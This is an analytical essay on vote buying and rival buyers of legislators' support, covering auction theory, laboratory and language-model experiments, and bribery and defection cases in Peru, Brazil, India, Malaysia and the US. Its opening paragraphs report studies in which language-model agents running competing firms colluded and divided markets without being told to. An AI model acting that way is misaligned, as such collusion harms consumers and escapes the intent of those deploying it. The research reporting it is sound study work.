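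Language models have made similar arrangements in simulated markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), models ran competing firms that sold several goods, and the firms divided up the market. In an experiment described in Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, firms run by models had partly specialised by the fifth round when told to compete, and had specialised by the second when given neutral instructions about efficiency. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other directly, and that the tendency to collude varied between models and with oversight.

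In these experiments, software agents reached such arrangements without instructions to collude. But the agents were sellers who would all profit from less competition. Two buyers who want opposite decisions have less to gain from colluding, so the findings apply best to buyers who can compromise or who care about different issues.

### Turning members against one another

Rival buyers can also offer different terms to different members and use the support of some to pressure the rest. Economists have studied this strategy, called divide and conquer, in markets where platforms connect two groups, such as shoppers and sellers. Caillaud and Jullien (2003), in *Chicken & Egg*, consider platforms that members of each group join only to reach the other. A newcomer can pay one group to join, and then recover the money from the other group, which has to follow.

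Suppose reaching the other group is worth 4 to the shoppers and 10 to the sellers, nobody can join two platforms, and running a platform costs nothing. A lone platform could charge each group the full amount and earn 14. If a newcomer appears but everyone expects the established platform to keep its users, the established platform can protect itself by paying the shoppers 6 and charging the sellers 10. To attract the shoppers, the newcomer would have to match the 6 and add 4 for the sellers they expect to lose, which uses up the entire 10 it could then charge the sellers. If it started with the sellers instead, it would lose money.

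The established platform still makes a profit of 4, although the newcomer is just as efficient. Shoppers and sellers together are 10 better off than with a lone platform, but the shoppers get the whole gain, and the sellers pay 10 in both cases.

Caillaud and Jullien find that this profit depends on people's expectations and on the kinds of offers that platforms can make. Competition would eliminate the profit if everyone could coordinate on the better deal, or if both groups benefited equally from reaching each other. If people can join both platforms, the profit can't exceed the cost of serving the two groups, which is zero here. But if platforms can't pay people to join, the newcomer can't overcome the expectation that everyone will stay with the established platform, which can then earn the full 14.

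Jullien (2011), in *Competition in Multi-sided Markets*, shows that divide and conquer can also hurt the platform that sets its prices first. Suppose each platform offers a service that people value highly even without the other group. The newcomer could then pay the shoppers 10 and charge the sellers 20. The sellers would accept, because staying with the established platform would cost them 10 and leave them without shoppers, whose presence is worth another 10. The newcomer would earn 10, and the established platform would have to accept a loss of 6 to keep it out.

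Jullien also finds that the first platform may choose not to serve one of the groups, because this makes competition less intense. If buyers of political support behaved the same way, a rival's arrival could leave some members without any offer.

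## Laboratory experiments with competing buyers

Fehrler and Schneider ran the first laboratory test of Groseclose and Snyder's model, with students in Zurich as the buyers and a computer program as the legislators. Each contest randomly paired two students, one backing a bill and the other opposing it. The backer gained 300 points if the bill passed, and the opponent gained 12, 60 or 180 if it failed. The backer had 400 points to spend and the opponent had 200, so the opponent could bid more than winning was worth. Each legislator voted for whichever side left it better off, and the buyers paid only for the votes they got.

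After three practice rounds, the students played seven scenarios once each, changing partners every round. In half the sessions the opponent saw the backer's offers before bidding, and in the other half both bid at once. Fehrler and Schneider report 162 students in total, but their breakdown lists 162 in these sessions alone and another 112 in sessions with three legislators.

In the "mixed" scenarios below, three legislators lean towards the bill by 12.5 and four lean against it by 19.5. The predictions and the observed coalitions, totals and levelling rates are for offers made in turn.

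| Opponent's limit | Legislators' leaning | Winning coalition: predicted / observed | Backer's total offers: predicted / observed | Levelled offers | Backer wins, offers in turn | Backer wins, simultaneous offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Almost none | 7 / 5.8 | 25 / 69 | 88% | 80% | 93% |
| 12 | 19.5 against | 4 / 5.1 | 128 / 149 | 90% | 73% | 75% |
| 60 | Almost none | 7 / 6.6 | 109 / 126 | 85% | 66% | 90% |
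| 60 | 19.5 against | 6 / 6.2 | 238 / 141 | 100% | 49% | 78% |
| 180 | 19.5 against | – | 0 / 18 | – | 0% | 48% |
| 12 | Mixed | 4 / 4.8 | 32 / 70 | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| 60 | Mixed | 6 / 6.1 | 142 / 138 | 35% | 49% | 78% |

Students bought supermajorities, and they mostly approached fewer legislators when the legislators leaned against the bill. But they were imprecise about the size of the majority. When a bare majority of four was cheapest, winning backers averaged about five votes, and when buying all seven was cheapest against a weak opponent, they averaged about six. In the five scenarios with identical legislators, the model's predictions explained 42% of the variation in how many legislators backers approached, but only 21% of the variation in how much they offered.

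### Why backers lost contests they could afford

According to the model, the backer should win every contest in the table except the one against an opponent with a limit of 180. In the two most expensive contests that it should have won, the backer won only 49% of the time.

When all seven legislators leaned against the bill and the opponent could spend at most 60, about a third of backers offered nothing. They may have been cautious because a backer who spent the required 238 would gain only 62, and a small mistake could be costly. For example, a backer who offers five legislators 45 each commits 225, just short of the required amount. The opponent can then win back two of them for 26 each, and the backer still owes the other three a total of 135 even though the bill failed.

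In the mixed scenario with the same limit, backers offered 138 on average, close to the 142 they needed, but still lost half the time. They seem to have divided the money badly. Levelling requires only equal offers when legislators are identical, but in this scenario it requires offering much less to each supporter than to each reluctant legislator. Only 35% of winning backers levelled their offers, although 70% came within five points of doing so. The opponent's wins were all by four votes to three, which suggests that it found the legislators who cost least to win over and bought no more votes than it needed.

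Fehrler and Schneider infer that many students did not fully understand why they should leave no weak spots. The high levelling rates in the simpler scenarios don't contradict this, since equal offers are also the easiest to think of. These rates are also based on the backers who won, not all who bid, so they probably overstate how common levelling was.

Some backers lost because the opponent paid more than winning was worth to it, which explains 36% of the opponent's unexpected wins. Fehrler and Schneider suggest that some students enjoyed winning for its own sake. Part of their evidence is that in 14% of its wins, the opponent paid exactly one point more than winning was worth. But a point was worth only 0.02 Swiss francs, so this result is a poor guide to how much a real lobby would lose just to beat a rival.

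The model's predictions were still a good guide for backers, who earned the most when they offered about the predicted total or slightly more. Their errors shrank over the seven rounds.

### Simultaneous offers

The backer won more often in all seven scenarios when both sides bid at once, with an average win rate of 78% instead of 56%. Fehrler and Schneider had expected the opposite, based on the equilibria they calculated for three legislators.

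A likely reason is that an opponent who moves last can exploit the backer's mistakes, while one who bids at the same time has to guess where those mistakes are. With a limit of 180, opponents who moved last won every time and offered 8 on average. Opponents who bid at the same time as the backer offered 78 and won just over half the time.

In the three-legislator sessions, when the legislators had almost no preference, backers offered about 6.5 whether they bid first or simultaneously, although simultaneous bidding should have reduced their offers from 5 to 2.25. They won 83% of the time when they bid first and 93% when bidding was simultaneous. When the legislators leaned against the bill by 4.5, backers offered about 12 in both cases and won 74% and 80% of the time, respectively. Moving last therefore helped the bill's opponent win more often but hardly changed how much the backer paid.

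When backers made simultaneous offers to identical legislators, the predictions for offers made in turn explained only 10% of the variation in how many legislators they approached. Fehrler and Schneider wrote in their 2019 working paper that "most" of the results carried over to simultaneous offers. They changed this to "many" in the 2021 journal version, which seems more accurate.

### Bidding for one policy instead of a compromise

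The efficient result of a menu auction depends on lobbies making serious offers for compromises. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, tested whether people do this. They chose a game in which truthful offers lead to one decision, while simpler offers, where each lobby offers to pay for at most one policy, lead to another. The decision predicted by the simpler offers occurred in 65% of matches, and the one predicted by truthful offers occurred in less than 5%.

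In *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001), Kirchsteiger and Prat call the simpler outcome a "natural equilibrium" and show that it takes much less computation to find. A lobby making truthful offers has to price every policy the government might choose, while the simpler strategy requires a single bid.

If lobbies behaved this way in the earlier tariff example, the low tariff would lose and the government would collect 8 instead of 6. The government would then earn more from competition than the standard theory predicts, but competition would not produce the compromise that makes it look attractive. The evidence comes from only one game, so the 65% may not apply generally. Lobbyists who negotiate with each other might also do better than laboratory subjects.

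### How people divide a fixed budget

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presented the Colonel Blotto game as an election. Volunteers divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the candidate who made more trips to a state won it. The researchers then matched each of the 205 valid entries against every other entry once.

The winner put 21 trips in each of two states, 17 in another, 13 in each of two more, and 3 to 5 in each of the other four. About 55% of entrants also put more than 11 trips in exactly five states, the number needed to win. Over three tournaments with different sets of opponents, such entries scored 34 to 44 points more than those with only one state above 11, a group that includes the near-equal split. Concentrating on even fewer states gave no reliable advantage.

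Small differences in the number of trips mattered. Sending 21 trips to a state wins it against a rival who sends 20 to each of five states, and two or three trips are enough to win a state where the rival sends none. A buyer who bids without seeing its rival's offers can gain from such small differences, while a first mover in Groseclose and Snyder's model has to assume that the rival will see and exploit every gap.

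Dagaev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Avrahami and Kareev in which players with smaller budgets concentrated on some battlefields and abandoned the rest. A poorer rival should do this, since it can compete seriously for a few members but not all of them. The evidence on whether people play the exact equilibrium is mixed.

### Spending too much to win

Players in a Blotto game spend a fixed budget, so they can misallocate it but can't overspend. In other contests, buyers choose how much to spend, and they usually spend too much. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that subjects' median spending was 72% above the equilibrium prediction.

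In the earlier lottery contest, two buyers who each value a licence at 100 should spend 25 each. If they overspent by 72%, they would spend 43 each, raising their total from 50% of the prize to 86%. If three buyers overspent at the same rate, their total would be about 115, more than the prize is worth. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisit data from 30 lottery contests in which overspending increased with the number of contestants. Overspending was highest among people with a moderate amount to spend relative to the prize, and lower among those with very little or a lot.

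Sheremeta lists several possible explanations for overspending, including mistakes, the pleasure of winning, concern about what others earn and misjudged probabilities. If mistakes are the cause, professional buyers should overspend less as they gain experience, and subjects do improve somewhat. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) found that overspending was greatest in the first quarter of the experiment and then declined, but did not disappear. People also overspend less if they have had to earn the money they bid with. A company that answers to its shareholders may therefore be more careful than a student spending points an experimenter has just given them, though a politician or founder who badly wants to win may not be.

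### Promises, secrecy and small stakes

In Fehrler and Schneider's experiment, computerised legislators always took the better offer and buyers always paid. Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020), in *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, tested Prat and Rustichini's model, in which several lobbies bid for the decisions of several bodies, and also used computerised decision-makers. This design makes it easier to isolate the buyers' mistakes, but it can't show whether people would refuse a bribe, take money from both sides or demand more because they know their vote is decisive.

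People played every role in the experiment reported in *Tacit Lobbying Agreements* (2010). A lobbyist could give money to two competing candidates in the hope that both would propose lower taxes, but could not enforce the deal. Neither candidate could safely return the favour unless the other did too. Lobbying never worked when the three interacted only once, but in longer relationships it sometimes reduced redistribution substantially. Models with binding offers may therefore exaggerate what a buyer can achieve in a single deal, even without a rival.

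Simultaneous bidding hides each buyer's offer from the other, but it is a poor substitute for secrecy. A real briber may not know who else is bidding or what each legislator wants, and risks being caught. Fehrler and Schneider's students knew the legislators' preferences exactly and faced no legal risk. The 300 points for passing a bill were worth 6 francs, and students earned an average of 52 francs for a session of almost two hours.

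For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. They give good reason to expect that a stronger opponent will affect how many members a backer approaches, and that a last mover will exploit uneven offers. But the 49% win rate depends on who played, how much practice they had and how small the profit was.

### Language models as buyers

Dagaev and colleagues also entered language models in their election game. In one tournament, 207 entries from 26 models played against 207 entries from people, and people took the top ten places. About 85% of the models' allocations to individual states ended in 0, 1 or 2, and many were close to 11, the amount each state gets in an even split.

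The published scores imply an average of about 238 points for people and 175 for all the models together. Four models beat the average person, although none matched the winner's 357. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, xAI's Grok 4 averaged 291, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 averaged 277 and 268. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the result is weak evidence that people still have an advantage.

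The models submitted fixed strategies and could not learn from their opponents. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition between language models, uses a repeated version of the game in which each player divides 20 units among three fields in each of nine rounds. Its sample opening of 7, 7 and 6 would lose to 8, 8 and 4, but a player can respond in the next round.

There is less evidence about contests in which losing bidders also pay. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 studies comparing language models with people in strategic games and found none on lottery contests or all-pay auctions. In the games those studies covered, models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. If models also played closer to equilibrium in contests, they would waste less money than human buyers, but nobody had published a test.

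The closest experiment to vote buying is *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026). Four fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20b, played legislators and rival interest groups in disputes over 100 fictional bills. The groups first bid to influence the decision of a committee chair, who could reject a bill or choose one of six versions of it. Each group could offer a different sum for each option, as in a menu auction.

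The chair chose the option with the largest joint value for 50% of bills with gpt-oss-20b, 47% with Gemma, 28% with Qwen and 25% with Llama, compared with 14% expected from random choice. These rates are much higher than the 5% in Kirchsteiger and Prat's experiment, but the chair also considered the interests of the committee's members, which could lead it to the best option even if the groups' bids did not. About 90% of groups played by gpt-oss-20b, Gemma and Qwen offered money. With Llama, only about half of the groups that would gain from a bill offered money, and almost none of those that would lose did.

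If the committee approved a bill, the group that would gain from it made offers to individual legislators, and the group that would lose saw those offers and responded. Money seems to have made little difference at this stage. Removing both the groups' payments and their briefings to legislators changed the outcome of 17% of bills, while removing only the briefings changed 16%. Removing the budget negotiations also changed 16%, so some of these changes may be variation between runs.

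Briefings appeared to strongly affect some models. Legislators played by Qwen supported a bill about 90% of the time after hearing only from the group that would gain, and about 30% after hearing only from the group that would lose. But each group chose whom to brief, so part of this gap may reflect which legislators they chose.

The terms of payment were also unclear. Onami and colleagues write that a group paid only if the legislator voted as requested. But according to the legislators' prompts, the money would arrive as soon as they agreed and would stay with them "however the vote turns out". A legislator could reasonably conclude that it was free to take the money and vote the other way, which would make any bribe less effective.

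*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes closer to secret bidding. Language models elect a manager every five rounds, and rival candidates can offer individual voters deals that nobody else sees. This design could show whether a model still bids sensibly when it cannot see its rivals' offers.

PoliticalSim probably underestimates what stronger models could do. Three of its four models also played in Dagaev and colleagues' tournament, where Qwen3-14B averaged 147 points, gpt-oss-20b 93, and Llama-3.1-8B came last with 67. A model that divides a budget this badly is unlikely to find the cheapest way to break a coalition.

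## Records of legislators paid to change party

Fehrler and Schneider could see every offer their students made, but real buyers of votes seldom keep accounts. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, was an exception. He demanded receipts from the people he bribed and filmed them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid politicians, judges and television owners from 1998 to 2000.

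### Montesinos's price list

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to join Fujimori's party and five more to stay in their own parties as informants.

| Group | Typical monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 (a guess from incomplete data) |
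| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest three | Over $3 million |

McMillan and Zoido give monthly figures for nine of the twelve legislators who switched, which average $20,000. A member's official pay was about $4,500, plus about the same amount for expenses. One member refused $5,000 and held out for $20,000. Another got $50,000 after three weeks of bargaining in which her husband, a mayor, advised her.

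Montesinos bought two more votes than he needed, as models of oversized coalitions predict, so no single defector could bring down the majority. Nobody seems to have bid against him, but he still paid the members several times their salaries, because even a lone buyer has to compensate legislators for risking their reputations and possibly prison.

Montesinos wanted only 17 of the 69 opposition members, so he could easily replace a politician who refused a bribe. But he needed every major television channel, because any one that stayed independent could expose him to the whole country. McMillan and Zoido argue that each channel could therefore demand a large share of what complete silence was worth to him. They add that television could alert all citizens at once, and that the channels' owners were richer than the politicians.

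The prices are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but audience size clearly mattered. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got three times as much as Channel 2, while a smaller channel accepted $50,000 to fire two journalists. If the payments had depended only on the power to expose Montesinos, they would have been more similar.

Montesinos could also use threats. Baruch Ivcher, who owned Channel 2, said he turned down $19 million. The government then stripped him of his citizenship, and a judge gave the channel to shareholders friendlier to the government. The backlash included protests in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives, but Ivcher's treatment probably reduced what Montesinos had to pay the other owners.

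Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners valued its reputation highly. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a legislator $15,000. Channel N showed it repeatedly, the other channels followed, and the government collapsed, even though nobody had outbid Montesinos.

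Without that tape, most of these prices would probably still be secret. Peru's Congress has published only a fraction of the more than 1,600 tapes it holds, and some of the figures come from Montesinos or his bookkeeper. Deals usually come to light when someone leaks them, quarrels with the buyer or loses power. A buyer who needed only two votes and paid for them quietly might leave no trace. We therefore can't tell from exposed deals how often bribery succeeds or what a legislator usually costs, and we learn very little from them about offers that members refused or rivals' losing bids.

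### Public money and secret payments in Brazil

More than a third of the deputies in Brazil's lower house changed party during a typical term in the 1990s. In *Parties for Rent?*, Desposato (2006) studied which party each deputy chose each month from 1991 to 1998.

His model predicts that a deputy choosing between two otherwise identical parties would have a 68% chance of picking one in the president's coalition over one in opposition. Among deputies with the least educated constituents, 79% would choose the state governor's party over an opposition party, compared with 53% of those with the most educated constituents. Presidents and governors were in effect rival buyers, offering public works and jobs that parties out of office could not match. These offers were mostly legal.

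But deputies also cared about policy, and would choose an ideologically close party over a very distant one 86% of the time. Where voters were loyal to a party, its deputies almost never left. A later study of Brazilian senators, Couto et al. (2024), found that ideological distance was the main reason for switching. So the number of switches greatly overstates the number of purchases.

Cash payments to Brazilian deputies became public in 2005, in a scandal known as the *mensalão*, or "big monthly payment". Roberto Jefferson, who led a party allied with the government, told a newspaper that the governing Workers' Party was paying allied deputies 30,000 reais a month, then about $12,000. In 2012 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted 25 people and concluded that the money had bought support in Congress. The defendants said the money was undeclared campaign funding.

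The court's verdict establishes that payments took place, but it is weaker evidence of the price of a deputy. Much of the money went in lump sums to the leaders of allied parties, who could keep it or share it out. Jefferson said that his party had received only 4 million of the 20 million reais it was promised. A seller cannot sue a buyer for breaking an illegal promise, but can expose the deal in the press.

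In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a deputy's seat belonged to the party, so a deputy who left the party could lose the seat. Electoral rules made an exception for deputies who left to found a new party, and in 2011 dozens did so together.

### Rival bidders in India

In India, defections rose sharply after a second serious buyer of legislators' support appeared. The Congress party dominated national and state politics until 1967, and most defectors joined it. That year it suffered heavy losses, and legislators began moving both to and from Congress. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The anti-defection law that does not aid stability*, 542 state legislators changed allegiance between the elections of 1951 and 1967, about 34 a year. There were 438 defections in roughly the twelve months after February 1967.

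The main reward for defecting was office. A government committee found that 116 of 210 defectors in seven states became ministers in governments they had helped to form. Competition for their support therefore seems to have brought members good rewards while making coalitions less stable. The 1967 results also left many state governments with narrow majorities, which would have made each member more valuable even to a single buyer.

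Party leaders now often respond by moving their legislators to guarded hotels and resorts until a vote is over. Keeping rivals away from legislators is much cheaper than paying the legislators enough to refuse any counter-offer. When the Congress government of Madhya Pradesh was losing its majority in March 2020, rebel members stayed at a resort in Bengaluru, in a state governed by the rival Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Congress took its remaining members to Jaipur, in a state it governed, and the BJP moved its members to a hotel near Delhi.

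Proof of cash payments is rare. In 1993 India's minority government survived a no-confidence vote with the help of members whom investigators accused of taking bribes. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that those who had taken money and then voted were immune from prosecution, but that one who had abstained was not. It overturned this ruling in 2024.

The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), an Indian campaign group, publishes counts of legislators who change party. ADR's *170 MLAs left Congress join other parties during polls held between 2016-2020* covers 405 state legislators who switched and then stood for election again. Of these, 170 left Congress and 18 left the BJP, while 182 joined the BJP and 38 joined Congress. Telangana Today reported that ADR also attributed the fall of five state governments to defections.

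These counts show which side was gaining members, but not why. In DW's *India election* (2024), a former Congress worker in Assam who had joined the BJP said his old party was "never going to come to power". A party that looks likely to win can attract people without offering them anything extra, while its rival would have to pay them just to stay.

### What the anti-defection law forbids

India's parliament passed an anti-defection law in 1985 as the Tenth Schedule of the constitution. Legislators lose their seats if they voluntarily give up membership of the party that nominated them, or if they vote against its instructions. Independents lose theirs if they join a party after the election.

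The original law made two exceptions for groups. Legislators kept their seats if at least a third of their party's members in the house split from it, or if two-thirds agreed to merge with another party. Buyers soon used the first exception to break up rival parties, and Goa had seven different chief ministers between 1990 and 2000. Parliament abolished that exception in 2003. The same amendment limited the number of ministers and barred disqualified defectors from becoming ministers until they won another election.

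Under India's anti-defection law, the Speaker decides whether a member has broken the law, and the Speaker usually belongs to the governing party. PRS Legislative Research describes a Manipur legislator who was elected for Congress in 2017 and became a minister in a BJP government. The Speaker left the case undecided for more than three years, until the Supreme Court intervened. In Tamil Nadu in the late 1980s, a Speaker who sided with one faction of a divided party instantly disqualified 27 members of the rival faction during a confidence vote. A government can therefore offer defectors some protection from the law that its rivals can't offer.

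Members can also avoid disqualification by resigning. *Fluid Friendships*, on derek.in, which appears to be an opposition politician's website, says the coalition governing Karnataka in 2018 had 115 of the 224 seats. Four defectors would have put it in a minority. The same result required seven resignations, because a resignation takes a vote from one side without adding it to the other.

More than enough members resigned or stayed away in 2019 to bring down the government. The BJP took power and won 12 of the 15 by-elections held that December. Ten of the winners who had changed sides became ministers two months later. The law made the purchase more expensive, since the buyer needed more members and had to help them win back their seats. It also gave the members a strong reason to care whether the buyer's side won.

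### Buying two-thirds of a party

The merger exception protects defectors only if their group is large enough. Several groups have been at or very close to the minimum size.

| Party and house | Members | Minimum for a merger | Members who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, Goa assembly, 2022 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Bahujan Samaj Party, Rajasthan assembly, 2019 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Trinamool Congress, lower house of Parliament, 2026 | 28 | 19 | 20 |
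| Shiv Sena (UBT), lower house of Parliament, 2026 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

PRS Legislative Research's *Why anti-defection law must not be saved* reports that the Rajasthan members joined Congress, which governed the state. The BJP or its allies gained the others.

In theory, this rule helps a party leader who can make counter-offers. Ten of the 28 Trinamool members could have blocked a merger by staying loyal. By the earlier formula, a buyer who had to commit first would need up to 2.8 times (28/10) the leader's budget to be sure of success. But the leader had just lost power in West Bengal and had little to offer. Sen (2026), in *The TMC Disintegrates in Bengal*, also blames the party's weak organisation and discontent over the rise of the leader's nephew.

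The Trinamool rebels joined a little-known party and then supported the BJP-led alliance. In *Manufacturing Artificial Majorities* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Anmol Jain alleges that ruling parties offer legislators bribes and have the government bring false charges against those who refuse, but he doesn't document a payment to any of the rebels. If the allegation about charges is correct, an opposition party could match a bribe and still lose the legislator, because it can't offer protection from prosecution.

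Jain also argues that these mergers break the law. He reads the law as requiring the original party to decide to merge first, and two-thirds of its legislators to approve afterward. The rebels treat the agreement of two-thirds of the legislators as enough. Bakshi (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Issues Notice On Kapil Sibal's Petition Challenging 10th Schedule Interpretation* that the Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to consider a challenge to the rebels' interpretation.

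The defections mattered because the government had failed in April 2026 to pass bills redrawing the electoral map. It tried again in December, and the lower house approved a constitutional amendment by 363 votes to 166, according to LiveLaw's *Delimitation : Lok Sabha Passes Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill By 363-166* (2026). The amendment needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 353. Outlook India's *Why Anti-Defection Law Did Not Stop MPs From Voting On Delimitation Bills* reports that the 20 Trinamool rebels voted in favour while challenges to their seats were pending.

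If all 20 had voted against it, the amendment would have failed with 343 votes. If they had abstained, it would have passed by three votes, because fewer votes would have been needed. No single rebel was pivotal, but the group was, provided that its members were otherwise willing to oppose the amendment.

India's law seems to have shifted the market towards larger groups without ending it. Hindustan Times' *111 lawmakers switched sides after elections in 2022-2026, says ADR report* (2026) counts 26 defectors in the lower house of Parliament, seven in the upper house and 78 in state assemblies. The lower-house total matches the 20 Trinamool plus six Shiv Sena (UBT) members, and the upper-house total matches a group of seven who left the Aam Aadmi Party for the BJP, so probably nobody in the national Parliament defected alone.

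### Malaysia's changes of government

Malaysia changed prime minister twice between the elections of 2018 and 2022. In February 2020 the prime minister's party, Bersatu, left the governing coalition, and eleven legislators left another governing party. Rival leaders competed for the support of a majority of the 222 members of parliament until the king appointed Muhyiddin Yassin of Bersatu. Muhyiddin named about 70 ministers and deputy ministers and gave other supporters posts at state companies. These appointments are on the public record. Politicians also accused one another of offering cash.

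Muhyiddin's small majority gave each group of his supporters great bargaining power. In August 2021 part of UMNO, the largest party in his coalition, withdrew its support and he resigned. His successor, Ismail Sabri Yaakob of UMNO, protected himself by promising the main opposition coalition reforms, including a law against defection, in return for its promise not to bring him down. The reforms benefited people beyond the members whose votes he needed.

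Malaysia's law against changing party took effect in October 2022. Members lose their seats if they leave the party they were elected for, or if they were elected as independents and then join one. Unlike India's law, it has no exception for two-thirds of a party's legislators. But members keep their seats if their party expels them, and a whole party can still change coalition, as Bersatu did in 2020.

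From late 2023, six members of Malaysia's Bersatu party changed sides without leaving it by declaring their support for Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim. Several said they needed government funds for their constituencies. Bersatu tried to have their seats declared vacant, but the Speaker ruled in July 2024 that they could keep them. Since the law punishes members for leaving a party but lets them vote against it, a government can still buy votes one at a time.

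## Records of spending by opposing lobbies and campaign groups

In the United States, organised interests spend most of their political money on lobbyists, campaign donations and advertising, and they have to disclose much of it. Researchers can therefore compare what opposing sides spent and ask whether they were bidding against each other.

### Why political spending is so small

If lobbies were bidding up the price of policy, their spending should be related to the policy's value. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the spending was tiny by comparison. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and their staff gave $13.2 million, while the government signed defence contracts worth about $134 billion.

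Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann that a $3,000 donation from the sugar industry almost guaranteed a House member's vote for the sugar subsidy in 1985. The subsidy survived 267 to 146, and Stratmann estimated that it would have lost 203 to 210 without the donations. By his estimates, the industry gained 64 votes for about $192,000, although it needed only four. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

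Groseclose and Snyder's model would explain the 60 extra votes as protection against a rival. But at $3,000 a vote, an opponent could have reversed the result by winning back 61 members for about $183,000, very little compared with the $1.1 billion a year the subsidy cost consumers. If deterrence kept opponents away, they must have expected the growers to respond with much larger offers, as in Dekel and colleagues' model. A simpler explanation is that each consumer lost only a few dollars a year, and nobody had organised them to bid.

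Theorists have also suggested that money buys so much because politicians compete for it. *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere 2013) describes an extreme case in which many politicians want one firm's support, so the firm gets an enormous return on a tiny payment. The 2003 paper calls such models unrealistic because they assume that no other donors enter. Returns this high should have led many more firms to donate. Yet 40% of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee (PAC), the body through which a company's managers give to candidates. Only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

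Deterrence could explain why a firm doesn't oppose a stronger lobby, since a firm that expects to lose has no reason to bid. It explains less well why so many firms don't try to buy favours that nobody would oppose.

Ansolabehere and colleagues prefer the explanation that donations usually buy little. They surveyed nearly 40 papers on donations and votes in Congress, and about three-quarters of the estimates showed either no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In their own test, they measured how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. The test included money from companies and labour unions, which often oppose each other.

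In a simple comparison between members, those who received an extra $60,000 from companies scored about 2 points higher on the Chamber's 100-point scale, and those who received an extra $50,000 from unions scored about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30 points. When the researchers followed the same members over time, neither kind of donation had a detectable effect. This suggests that companies and unions mostly give to members who already agree with them.

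The test is good evidence against a general market in votes, but it could easily miss a purchase like the sugar industry's. The Chamber's score averages votes on 12 to 20 bills, so buying a few votes on one bill would barely change it. The score also omits favours that never reach a vote, such as a clause added in committee.

Most of the $3 billion came from people who were probably not trying to buy anything. About 21 million individuals gave an average of $115 each, which Ansolabehere and colleagues compare to giving to charity. When candidates need more money, they turn mainly to these people. Individuals supplied 48% of campaign funds in safe House seats and 60% in the closest races, while the share from PACs fell from 46% to 31%. Small donors therefore limit a lobby's influence in a way the bidding models leave out. Although they make no offer on the sugar bill, their money makes it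 easier for a legislator to do without the sugar industry's.

Donations are also only part of what lobbies spend. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what their PACs gave to candidates. Donations may help a lobbyist get a meeting, or help elect a politician who already agrees with the donor. The parties differ enough to make electing an ally look attractive, but an extra $100,000 probably changed the result of a typical House race by no more than one percentage point. Each firm in an industry also has reason to let the others pay.

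### Estimates of what governments want

Economists can use Grossman and Helpman's trade-policy model to estimate how much a government values public welfare relative to contributions. Goldberg and Maggi did this when they tested the model on US data from 1983, when much of the country's protection came from quotas and other non-tariff barriers. Ederington and Minier (2008) report that Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000) also found a pattern of protection consistent with the model.

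The weight on welfare was harder to believe. Goldberg and Maggi estimated it at between 50 and 88 times the weight on contributions, which they called "surprisingly high". A weight of 50 would cut the 50% tariff in the earlier example to about 0.8%. A lobby with no rival would have to pay at least $50 million for a policy that did $1 million of net harm. If politicians were this expensive, the small donations lobbies make should buy almost no harmful policies.

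Rivalry between lobbies could also keep protection low, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason. In this model, lobbies block one another's tariffs only if most people belong to a lobby, and later estimates with fewer people in lobbies still implied that the government puts a large weight on welfare.

The fit may also mean less than it first appeared to. Krishna and co-authors simulated a simpler world in which an industry gets a quota when imports surge, but only if it is organised. Nobody in this simulation bids for policy, yet the standard test still produced estimates that seemed to support Grossman and Helpman. The test can show that organised industries get different treatment, but it is weak evidence that they get it by outbidding anyone.

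### Whether the richer side wins

For their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, sorted the participants on each issue into sides, and compared the sides' resources with what they achieved. Richer sides did only slightly better, and the defenders of existing policy usually won. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, so the sides tended to be more evenly matched in resources than the individual groups were.

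These findings count against the idea that policy simply goes to the highest bidder. They provide less evidence about deterrence, because a group that expects to lose may never start lobbying, and its issue would then be missing from the sample or appear to have only one side. The remaining contests would tend to be ones where money was fairly balanced. Existing policy may also reflect earlier victories by the rich, in which case defending it successfully is partly a benefit of wealth.

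### AI campaign groups in the 2026 midterms

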